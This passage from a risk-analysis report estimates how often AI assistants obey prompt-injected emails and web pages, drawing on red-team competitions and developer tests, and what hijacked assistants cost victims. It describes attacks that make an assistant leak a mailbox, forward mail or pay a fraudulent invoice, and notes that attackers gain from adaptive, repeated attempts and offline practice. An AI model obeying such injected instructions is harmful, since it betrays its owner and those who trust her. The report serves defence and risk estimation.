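Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI in January 2026 and presented them at the Black Hat conference on August 5. Zenity says no patch exists, because such a browser is designed to read pages and act on them. OpenAI says it deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* Both statements can be true if the update made the attacks harder but not impossible. OpenAI had already decided to close Atlas on August 9, but it says the same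 protections now cover browsing in its ChatGPT app.

### Choosing victims when each one costs less

In the earlier selection example, each successful attack brought in $6,000 and 1 person in 10,000 was a viable target. If each attack costs less, the attacker can choose targets based on much weaker evidence that they are viable.

| Cost per attack | Successes needed to break even | How much more common the sign must be among viable people |
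|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1 in 20 | 500 times |
| $30 | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| $3 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |

In the same example's city of one million, the attacker targeted only people who showed a sign found in half of viable people and 1 percent of everyone else. This was ruinous at $300 per attack. At $30 he roughly breaks even, and at $3 he makes about $270,000. Below 60 cents he can profit without using the sign, because attacking the whole city would cost less than the $600,000 he could take from its 100 viable people.

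Cheaper attacks would also increase the number of people worth targeting. An attacker who could take $50 from someone wouldn't spend $300 on the attack, but he may spend $3. Being unremarkable protects ordinary users only while attacks are expensive, so they lose more of their protection than rich people do when attacks become cheaper.

A tailored email already costs far less than 60 cents, but the other parts of an attack have not become cheaper at the same rate. The attacker still has to get into accounts, move money past the bank and pay money mules. He bears these costs for each success, so they reduce his gain. If they take $5,000 of the $6,000 gain, then at $3 per attack he needs a sign that is 30 times more common among viable people, rather than 5 times. At that point, the cost of collecting the money limits him more than the cost of tailoring.

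### Defenders can automate too

Heiding and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It detected 97 percent of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, which would mean six false alarms daily for someone who gets 40 outside emails a day. The result is still promising, because the university's filter caught almost nothing.

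Automation also leaves traces that a filter can use. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names in their own campaign followed a pattern that would have exposed it once noticed. An attacker can keep changing names and domains, but that adds to the cost. Heiding and colleagues nevertheless think that language models help attackers far more than defenders. They may be right about phishing aimed at people. The balance is less clear for payloads aimed at assistants, because the maker of an assistant can protect all its users with one update, whereas people's susceptibility to phishing can't be fixed that way.

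### Adding automated attacks to the estimate

The only available starting point for an estimate is the rate of tailored phishing of any kind. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda study in which spear phishing made up 0.1 percent of phishing emails. At that rate, the ordinary user, assumed to get about 15 phishing emails a year, would get 0.015 tailored ones. If 1 in 10 of those carried a payload, her assistant would encounter 0.0015 such emails a year. If automation raised the tailored share to 10 percent, that number would rise to 0.15.

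The cost to her of the higher encounter rate depends on whether automated attacks work like targeted ones or like mass ones. With the earlier illustrative figures for targeted attacks (the assistant obeys 20 percent, half of the actions go through and a success costs $5,000), her expected yearly loss rises from 75 cents to $75. If automated attacks work no better than mass payloads and take only $500 per success, the higher encounter rate costs her 75 cents a year. A $75 loss would be about ten times her loss from mass email, so automated attacks could become her largest risk, though no measurements so far show that they have.

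The freelancer should probably double these encounter rates. Software can tailor emails only to people it can find. It found about half of the university's staff, and the freelancer's website makes her easy to find. The exposed person's estimate changes less because her enemy was already willing to spend the time. Carlini and colleagues expect current models to give states little extra help, since states already have the resources they need. A former partner with a motive but no technical skill may gain more if software can write the payload for him.

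## How often assistants obey injected instructions

The estimates so far used placeholder rates, assuming that an assistant obeys 2 percent of mass-distributed payloads and 20 percent of targeted ones. Testers have measured the real rates many times, but their results are hard to use. Published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 alone include 0, 2, 17.8, 78.6 and 100 percent. These can all be right because the testers counted different things.

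### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the assistant follows the payload's instructions. To use this rate, an owner needs to know what task the testers gave the assistant, which payloads they tried, how many attempts they allowed, which safeguards they left on, and whether they counted an attack as successful only if the assistant completed the harmful action.

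Weak payloads produce low rates of obedience on almost any system. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* therefore describes tests that use software to make the payloads as strong as it can. Google tries them on many conversations that the attacker knows nothing about, so a payload has to work whatever the user has been discussing. A stranger who emails the translator wouldn't know what the conversation was about either.

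The number of attempts can change the result even more. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The Decoder reports that more than 62,000 of the attacks (3.4 percent) succeeded and that every system failed at least once. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes the outcome both as a 100 percent success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. An owner who used the 100 percent figure to estimate her risk from each attack would overstate it about thirtyfold.

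It matters which safeguards were on during a test, because the formula has a separate term for the chance that no safeguard stops the action. If testers left the filters and confirmation steps on, their rate already includes some of that protection, and multiplying by a further 50 percent would count it twice. The second term should then cover only the safeguards the test left out, such as a bank that refuses a payment. If testers measured the model alone, the second term has to cover all the safeguards.

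### Payloads copied from real pages

The injections most relevant to an ordinary web user are those already on the web. Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 differently worded injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's source code), the server's full response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. This made 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every answer by hand.

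| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Rate | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Closed models are those whose makers keep the model itself private, as OpenAI does with GPT. Their rate is probably the most relevant because they power most commercial assistants, but the 0.6 percent figure is an average over the four page formats, and the format made a large difference. On plain text, small models obeyed 8.0 percent of the time and the other groups between 2.4 and 3.4 percent. The closed models had only 200 plain-text runs, so a rate in that range means all five of their failures were on plain text, or 2.5 percent of those runs.

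Plain text is riskier because it lacks the HTML markup that shows a sentence was hidden, such as a comment tag or white text on a white background. Without that markup, an injected instruction looks like part of the article. Owners usually can't find out which format their assistant uses, so 2.5 percent is the more cautious figure.

A low rate can reflect failed runs rather than resistance. Models obeyed only 0.2 percent of injections in full server responses, but 25.8 percent of those runs ended in an error because the material was too long for some of the models. In six runs, the model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

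The experiment's main weakness as an estimate of how often assistants would obey a thief is that the models were summarising and had no tools. Obeying meant writing random numbers or praising a website. A model that does this might still refuse to forward bank statements, because that request is more obviously wrong. But most of these injections were written by people who copied a stock phrase, and a thief has reason to try harder, so the experiment is good evidence about careless payloads but weak evidence about careful ones.

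### Payloads written to succeed

The range of 0.5 to 8.5 percent in the earlier example came from a later Gray Swan competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes, report that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The participants were trying to take control of an agent without its user noticing, which is harder than just making it obey, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

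The attack success rate in a competition counts every failed draft. An entrant might revise a payload 200 times before finding a version that works every time. Their success rate at that point would be about half a percent, but a criminal would send only the final version.

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a standard test. Developers now report the results in their system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Testers attack each scenario repeatedly and estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same kind of results for Astra, based on 1,810 attacks. Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker.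 Its results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Obeyed at least once in 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
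| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

The two developers report different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests can't have been identical, and the fourfold gap between Opus 5 and Astra isn't a reliable measure of their relative resistance. Comparisons within one publisher's results are safer. Astra failed less than a third as often as Sol in OpenAI's results. The best and worst models in Gray Swan's tracker differ by a factor of about 40, which is far too large a gap to come from small differences in method. iAfrica reports that open models generally did worse, which matters to people who run one at home to keep their email private.

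Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good result. A bigger worry is that nearly every figure in the table depends on one company's collection of attacks, so a model could do well and still fail against a style of attack that the collection lacks.

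The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's version are also a fixed set. People revised them during the competitions, mostly against other models, but not in response to Astra. An adaptive attacker, who changes the payload after seeing how the assistant responds, can succeed much more often.

In Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan test, Opus 4.8 obeyed injected instructions in 0.5 percent of single attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted in real time succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts across 129 browser environments, before Anthropic's safeguards were active. The second rate is about 60 times the first. Adaptation may explain much of that difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the tasks also differed.

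Its successor, Opus 5, did far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the areas where Opus 5 improved most. Some attacks may still succeed. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which here is 2.3 percent.

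### What safeguards change

Developers add software that scans what a model reads and checks what it does. Anthropic tested such safeguards on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, using an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, the model obeyed 8.0 percent of attacks. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 percent, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4 percent. A product description that mentions "safeguards" therefore does not show how much they help unless it includes a measurement.

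Safeguards helped less against a longer series of attacks. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, where the model sees a screen and clicks. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A filter that stops most single messages can easily let through at least one of 200, though the shorter and longer tests also differ in other ways.

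In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Results from the LivePI benchmark suggest that the channel matters too. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026) lists attack success rates from 2 percent for Opus 4.6 to 20 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026) lists a rate of 100 percent for the same five models. Wizwand is a leaderboard that collects other people's results, and Opus 4.6's 2 percent represents one successful attack in 50 tests. The payloads may also have differed between the channels. Still, the gap suggests that an assistant that handles email safely may not be safe in a chat with strangers.

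### A test on an email assistant

The most useful test for the translator is one OpenAI ran on "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously and read new email as it arrives. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. GPT-Red had information about what the agent was doing, which tools it had and when it had to ask for confirmation. It used emails with realistic senders to try to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or redirect payments.

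In one version, OpenAI sent the agent 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and repeated this 100 times. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a harder version, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote one email in response to the agent's replies and tool calls. It failed in all 100 campaigns, which included 2,638 attempts.

The 3 ÷ n rule puts the rate in the first version below 0.02 percent per email. But the 16,600 emails aren't independent tests, because one attacker wrote them all and each agent received 166. Counting the 100 campaigns in the harder version is safer and gives an upper limit of about 3 percent per campaign. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so they may resist this attacker better than an unfamiliar one.

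Human testers found problems even though no attack succeeded in an automated test. They made no progress with attachments or hidden instructions, but their early tests showed that the agents needed stricter rules about disclosing sensitive information and about when to ask the user. OpenAI changed the rules and repeated some of the tests. It says the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several channels, and were often hard to reproduce.

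OpenAI tested the agent with its confirmation rules in place. In the cases OpenAI's staff inspected, the agent often withheld the action and asked the user. The result of zero therefore applies to an agent that pauses for approval, and a user who approves requests without reading them loses some of that protection.

GPT-Red had much more success against older models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that, in a copy of the arena from the 272,000-attempt competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while people succeeded in only a small share. SecurityWeek describes an earlier adaptive method that worked in 99.8 percent of email tests on Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent on Gemini 2.5. Newer models have replaced these, so the rates are dated, but people whose assistants still run on models from 2025 should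 not assume that the results for Astra apply to them.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The formula can be checked against tests that report success rates for both a single attempt and a series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides the figures for Opus 4.5.

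| Test | One attempt | Series | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the chance of success every time, and the error is largest for the long series of attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model obeys 10 percent of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never obeys in the other nine. Its average rate is 1 percent, so the formula predicts a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance is 10 percent, because repeated attempts never succeed in the other nine scenarios.

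An attacker also learns little from repeating the same payload, since a model that ignored an email yesterday will probably ignore an identical one today. In real use, after a failed attempt, the mail provider may block the sender, or the assistant may warn its owner about them.

An attacker who learns from each attempt can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because his later attempts are better than his earlier ones. He can also practise unobserved. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. A criminal can do much the same by subscribing to the same assistant the translator uses and practising on his own account. She might receive only one email, sent after hundreds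 of practice attempts.

### Which rate belongs to which attacker

A mass-distributed payload usually gets one attempt each time an assistant reads it, and its author can't adapt the text to the reader. The success rate for a single attempt with fixed text is therefore the right starting point. For leading closed models, measured rates range from 0.2 percent (Opus 5 against Gray Swan's attacks) to 2.5 percent (closed models reading real injections as plain text). The 2 percent used so far is near the top of that range. At 0.5 percent, the ordinary user's expected yearly loss from mass email would fall from $7.30 to about $1.80.

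Successful attacks would probably be concentrated in short periods, which a yearly average doesn't show. A careful criminal will test payloads until one works on a popular assistant, then send it before the maker notices, rather than send a million copies of one that works once in 200 attempts. If such a payload circulated for one week of the year, and the assistant obeyed half the copies it read that week and none at other times, the average over a year of steady traffic would be about 1 percent. That is still within the range, but nearly all the losses would fall in one week, on people who use the same product. Users of other products would also suffer some losses, since 15 to 50 percent of attacks also work on models other than the one the attacker designed them for, according to Zou.

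For a persistent targeted attacker, risk is best measured by the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. This figure already accounts for repeated attempts, so the owner multiplies it by the number of campaigns she expects, not the number of messages. The 15-attempt results suggest a chance of 2 to 10 percent for the leading models. Those tests used fixed attacks, but a capable attacker can adapt, so 2 to 30 percent is a more realistic range for an owner who faces one.

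The earlier calculation gave the exposed person two successful attacks a year from 20 messages. If those messages form one campaign and half of the actions still go through, the new range gives a 1 to 15 percent chance of a successful attack in the year. The old figure was too high for a current leading assistant because it treated every message as an independent chance, but it may be about right for a weak one. With the worst models in Gray Swan's tracker, a campaign of 15 messages would nearly always make the assistant obey at least once.

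The success rate of an automated tailored attack is harder to estimate. Like a mass payload, such an attack typically sends each victim only one or a few messages, but software may have refined them beforehand. GPT-Red's failure against the email agent suggests a rate well below 1 percent for the best products, while the adaptive browser test on Opus 4.8 without safeguards suggests a rate far above 1 percent. Criminals don't have GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal, but they may build something similar. For now, 2 percent seems reasonable. That rate would cut the $75 in the earlier pessimistic calculation to $7.50.

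An owner of an open model should use much higher rates for all three kinds of attack. By the repeated-attempts formula, a 64.7 percent success rate within 15 attempts implies 7 percent per attempt, and 94.3 percent implies 17 percent. The formula tends to overestimate success over a series of attempts, so the true single-attempt rates are probably higher. At 17 percent, mass email would cost the ordinary user about $62 a year, all else being equal. Choosing a different model could therefore save her more than any other decision in the estimate so far.

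### Why one headline figure misleads

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate varies widely between tests. Help Net Security reports that it failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker types to the model, and in less than 3 percent of cases on several indirect injection benchmarks. When attackers had up to 15 attempts, it failed in 20 or 27 percent of Gray Swan's scenarios. Another OpenAI test used a message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had revised that test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour.

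High attack success rates often come from tests that give an expert unlimited attempts against a model without its safeguards. Few people will ever face such an attacker. When the reported rate is low, the test often covered only one channel and used known payloads that the developer had already trained the model to resist. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models passed nearly every case, so a high score on those tests no longer distinguishes a good assistant from a mediocre one.

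Newer models aren't always more robust. OpenAI's robustness score for GPT-5.5 was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, according to VentureBeat. If both scores came from the same attacks, the failure rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. Products also switch between models without telling the owner, and Schneier on Security notes that the other versions of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol. An assistant that uses a cheaper version to sort mail may not match its maker's best result.

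The low rates of 2026 may seem to conflict with 2025 statements from OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In November 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection a "hard, open problem" and said it expected work on it to continue, as work against ordinary scams does. In December, it doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. David C, writing for the Centre, attributed the difficulty to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data.

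These statements are about whether there will always be a payload that works, while the test results show how often the payloads people tried did work. Developers have greatly reduced that rate without building the missing boundary, and the new results don't indicate that they have built it. For the ordinary user, a fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 500 removes most of the expected loss. It is less reassuring for a journalist whose assistant can read the names of her sources, because a government can keep testing payloads on its own copy of the assistant until one works.

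## What a successful attack costs its victim

A more resistant assistant reduces how often attacks succeed, but not how much each successful attack costs. The estimates so far have used placeholder losses of $500 for an ordinary user hit by a mass-distributed payload and $5,000 for someone whose assistant can pay invoices or whom an attacker has targeted. The real loss depends on what the assistant had permission to do and whether the victim can recover any money.

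### What each permission exposes

An assistant that can only read mail can still leak the whole mailbox, as the Comet audit showed. Most old mail is worthless to a stranger, except for messages that contain private facts, such as a diagnosis, or give access to other accounts. A thief can ask a shop for a password reset, have the assistant pass him the link, and take over the account before the owner notices, so one leak can lead to several losses. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) says that more than one in four people who asked the charity for help were managing two or more incidents at once. The share among all victims is probably lower, because someone with one small problem has less reason to ask for help.

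If the assistant can also send email, the owner's contacts may be the first to lose money. For example, an attacker could use a translator's assistant to send her clients a convincing invoice with the attacker's account number. A client who pays it loses the money and might stop working with her. She would also have to send an embarrassing explanation to everyone else who received the invoice.

A hijacked assistant can make purchases and change settings on sites where the user is logged in. An unwanted purchase is usually the milder problem, because the shop may accept a return. A changed setting can do more damage because it stays in place. For example, a rule that forwards the user's mail to a stranger keeps working long after the attacker's instructions are gone.

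If the assistant has permission to make payments, an attacker could take whatever is in the account, up to any limit the bank sets. If the attacker deletes data, the owner loses whatever she can't restore or recreate. Crime statistics are little help in estimating the harm from deletion, because even for ransomware, the closest comparable crime, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) leaves lost files, time and business out of its loss figures.

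### Why access is not yet money

Herley's point about the shortage of money mules is part of a wider argument that getting into an account is much easier than getting money out of it. As evidence, Herley cites reports that criminals offered stolen bank logins for less than a penny per dollar in the account. Nobody would sell access to $10,000 for less than $100 if they could easily empty the account themselves. Herley considers email accounts worth even less. A thief can use one to reset a bank password, but the bank account is still hard to empty.

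Herley's argument is about the thief's income, so it explains why there are few attacks but doesn't show that each one does the victim little harm. The journalist Mat Honan lost his data even though his attackers made no money. The argument is also more than ten years old, and criminals have since found ways around the banks.

His argument largely fails for people who own cryptocurrency, because a thief can take it without a mule. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of this, but $7.2 billion came from fake investments, in which criminals persuade people to send the money themselves. A thief who controls an assistant can't send the owner's money this way unless the owner has a cryptocurrency account that the assistant can use. Opening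 a new account usually takes identity documents, so his argument still mostly holds for everyone else.

Instant payments weaken the argument less. A mule can pass the money on within seconds, before anyone notices, but the thief still needs a mule's account to receive it. Some thieves seem to have many such accounts. The FBI says one account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks.

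Banks can still recover stolen money if they act before it leaves the receiving account. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take in 3,900 cases, or 58 percent, though frozen money has not yet been returned to the victim. In one case, home buyers sent over $449,000 after an email from someone impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success, but the FBI's request revealed that all the money was still in the account. The 3,900 cases averaged about $300,000 each, so the 58 percent is a poor guide to what happens when someone loses $800.

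Extortion avoids the banks' defences because the victim makes the payment herself. It also gives value to mail that Herley would consider worthless, especially now that software can search a stolen mailbox for secrets. If the mailbox contains a damaging secret, access to it may now be nearly as valuable to an attacker as money. The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, with losses of $122.5 million, an average of about $1,400 per complaint. The average probably includes many people who paid nothing, and it leaves out people who paid and told nobody. The FBI says that shame often stops victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from reporting it.

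### What victims of similar crimes lose

No agency publishes losses from hijacked assistants, so this section estimates them from similar crimes. The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) count complaints, and Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives the FTC's median losses. Surveys also reach people who never complained. The research firm Javelin surveys about 5,000 American adults, and *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) analyses a much older government survey.

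| Crime | Mean loss | Median loss | People included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | $76,500 | – | About 4,700 complaints | FBI |
| Account takeover | $2,500 | – | An estimated 6 million victims | Javelin |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | – | 24,768 complaints | FBI |
| Identity theft | $5,900 | – | 31,675 complaints | FBI |
| Fraud that began with an email | $1,600 | $415 | Mean: 361,081 reports. Median: only those who lost money | Experian |
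| Misuse of a bank account | $680 | $200 | The 83% of victims who lost money | Harrell and Thompson |
| Misuse of an email or social media account | $2,730 | $200 | The 9% of victims who lost money | Harrell and Thompson |

The FBI, Javelin and Experian averages are total losses divided by the number of complaints or victims. In business email compromise, criminals use a hijacked or imitated email account to redirect a payment, often a large one between companies.

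The two mean losses for account takeover differ by a factor of 30, mainly because of who reports. Someone whose bank quickly refunds $80 has no reason to report the theft to the FBI. Javelin's figure is much closer to what an ordinary victim would lose, although it may include money that banks later refunded.

Median losses are lower than mean losses because a few people lose very large sums. About four in five people who reported an imposter scam to the FTC lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026), and the median loss among the rest was $700. Total losses were $3.5 billion, so the mean among those who lost money was about $17,500, or 25 times the median. The FTC's congressional testimony, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives the "average individual loss" from investment scams as over $10,000. This is evidently the median, since total losses divided by the number of reports is about $55,000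 and Experian gives a median of $10,400.

The expected yearly loss needs the mean, but the median is a better guide to what will happen to most victims.

Fraud statistics based on complaints understate national losses and overstate the average loss, because few victims complain and those who lost a lot are more likely to. The FTC cites research that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. Estimates that correct for underreporting depend heavily on assumptions about victims who didn't complain. The FTC says fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when they reported just over $12 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that losses in 2025 were seven times what people reported to the FBI.

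Surveys have problems besides the exaggerated answers that Florêncio and Herley found. *2026 Identity Fraud Study* (Sando, 2026), which presents Javelin's results, reports that scam losses fell by 45 percent in 2025 to just under $11 billion. Losses reported to the FTC rose that year to $15.9 billion, more than Javelin's estimate for the whole country. The definitions must differ, and Javelin says it revises its questions every year. Year-to-year changes in its estimates are therefore weak evidence about whether losses are rising.

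Harrell and Thompson's data is from 2021, but it is the most useful for the loss term because it shows what victims lost after refunds. Victims of email or social media account misuse lost an average of about $250 before refunds and $66 after them, counting the 91 percent who lost no money. For bank account misuse, refunds reduced the average loss by roughly three-quarters, from about $570 to $140.

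### Hours and distress

For most victims of email account misuse, the time they spend dealing with it is worth more than the money they lose. In Harrell and Thompson's survey, victims who had resolved the resulting financial problems spent an average of 3.8 hours and a median of one hour doing so. Sando reports an average of 17 hours for account takeovers in 2025. The two surveys cover different crimes and years, and the 3.8-hour average excludes victims who were still dealing with the problem. At an illustrative $30 an hour, the average time is worth $114 in the first survey and $510 in the second.

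Victim-support organisations see the worst cases. Experian reports that 48 percent of people who had asked the Identity Theft Resource Center for help were still dealing with the problem when surveyed, compared with 6 percent of victims who hadn't. An estimate based only on people who asked for help would greatly overstate the usual recovery time.

Among victims of email or social media misuse, 8 percent described their distress as severe and 18 percent as moderate. These percentages can help to estimate a monetary value for distress, which has no market price.

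### Who pays for a fraudulent transfer

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card or login, a victim who reports the theft promptly normally loses at most $50. But the rule protects her only if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning someone else made it without her authority and she gained nothing from it. Transfers by anyone she gave her card or login to are generally not covered until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

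That exclusion fits a nephew who borrows a card and overspends, but it is unclear whether it also covers an assistant that obeyed a stranger. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The law firm Goodwin likewise says in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, published on Mondaq, that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied the login, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reads the rule the same way and wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to change it. By contrast, Lande (2026) warns banks in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could dramatically increase the banks' own liability.

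The victim of a payload has a better argument than someone whose assistant bought the wrong printer by mistake. She can say that a thief caused the transfer by fraud, and the official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the card or login by fraud. The bank can answer that the thief never had her login, because the assistant used it for him. Regulators haven't settled the question, and at the start of 2026 neither federal regulators nor most state ones had issued specific guidance on payments by AI agents. In June, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) reported that the congressman had asked whether the law was certain enough about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong.

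Credit cards are somewhat safer. A purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Even then, the cardholder can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so it doesn't protect the freelancer if her assistant pays invoices from a business account.

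British rules give more protection to people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer themselves. When mandatory reimbursement began in October 2024, banks had to refund up to £85,000 per claim, less an excess of up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rules cover very small businesses as well as consumers, so they would protect the translator if she lived in Britain. They don't cover card payments, cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

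These rules describe a fraudster deceiving the customer, which doesn't clearly fit a payload that deceives her software. If she never consented to the payment, the rules on unauthorised payments should require the bank to refund her instead. The bank could dispute a claim under either set of rules by arguing that she authorised the assistant to pay and that nobody deceived her personally. It might also argue that giving an assistant her login was gross negligence. She has a good case, but she can't count on winning it quickly.

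The assistant's maker is unlikely to cover much of the loss. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American users limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month throughout that period, the limit was $240.

Because the law is so uncertain, the loss estimate should include the chance of no refund. If the freelancer's assistant pays a false $5,000 invoice and she thinks she has an even chance of recovering the money, her expected loss is $2,500 plus her time. The $5,000 loss in the earlier estimates therefore applies only if there is no refund or the invoice is larger.

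### Pricing exposed messages

Some harms, such as a neighbour reading about a user's miscarriage, have no market price, so the user has to choose one herself. She can ask how much she would pay to prevent the exposure and how much she would have to be paid to accept it. The second amount is usually higher, and the two give a range. It also helps to look for financial losses the exposure could cause. If an exposed diagnosis could lose her a client worth $8,000 a year, the price should be at least that.

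The price depends on who reads the messages. This illustrative calculation is for an ordinary user whose whole mailbox a thief has copied:

| What happens to the mail | Chance | Price to her | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks closely at it | 90% | $50 | $45 |
| A criminal threatens to publish something | 9% | $2,000 | $180 |
| People she knows read something intimate | 1% | $20,000 | $200 |
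| Total | | | $425 |

The least likely outcome accounts for nearly half of the total. If she would pay $100,000 to prevent it, the total rises to $1,225, so she should think most carefully about how much preventing it is worth to her.

The survey answers on distress give a rough check. If a mailbox owner would pay $2,000 to avoid severe distress and $300 to avoid moderate distress, the average cost is about $210 (7.9 percent of $2,000 plus 18 percent of $300). Those two amounts are her own judgement, and many of the people surveyed may have had an account that sent spam, which is less upsetting than having a stranger read their mail. A range of $200 to $1,200 seems reasonable for someone with an ordinary mailbox.

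Mailboxes also contain other people's secrets. A client who sent the translator a confidential contract never agreed to the risk, and the translator may decide to count the client's loss as her own. Some harms shouldn't be given a dollar value. If exposure could put a journalist's source in prison, the journalist should decide directly whether to accept that risk, because putting $1 million in the formula would only hide the decision. That harm belongs on the separate list of life-changing losses, with its yearly probability.

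### Losses for the three people

When a thief copies an ordinary user's mail, the user loses an average of $66 in money, $114 to $510 in time and roughly $200 to $400 in privacy, or about $400 to $1,000 in total. The $500 used so far is towards the lower end of that range, but it is close enough to keep because the privacy estimate is so rough.

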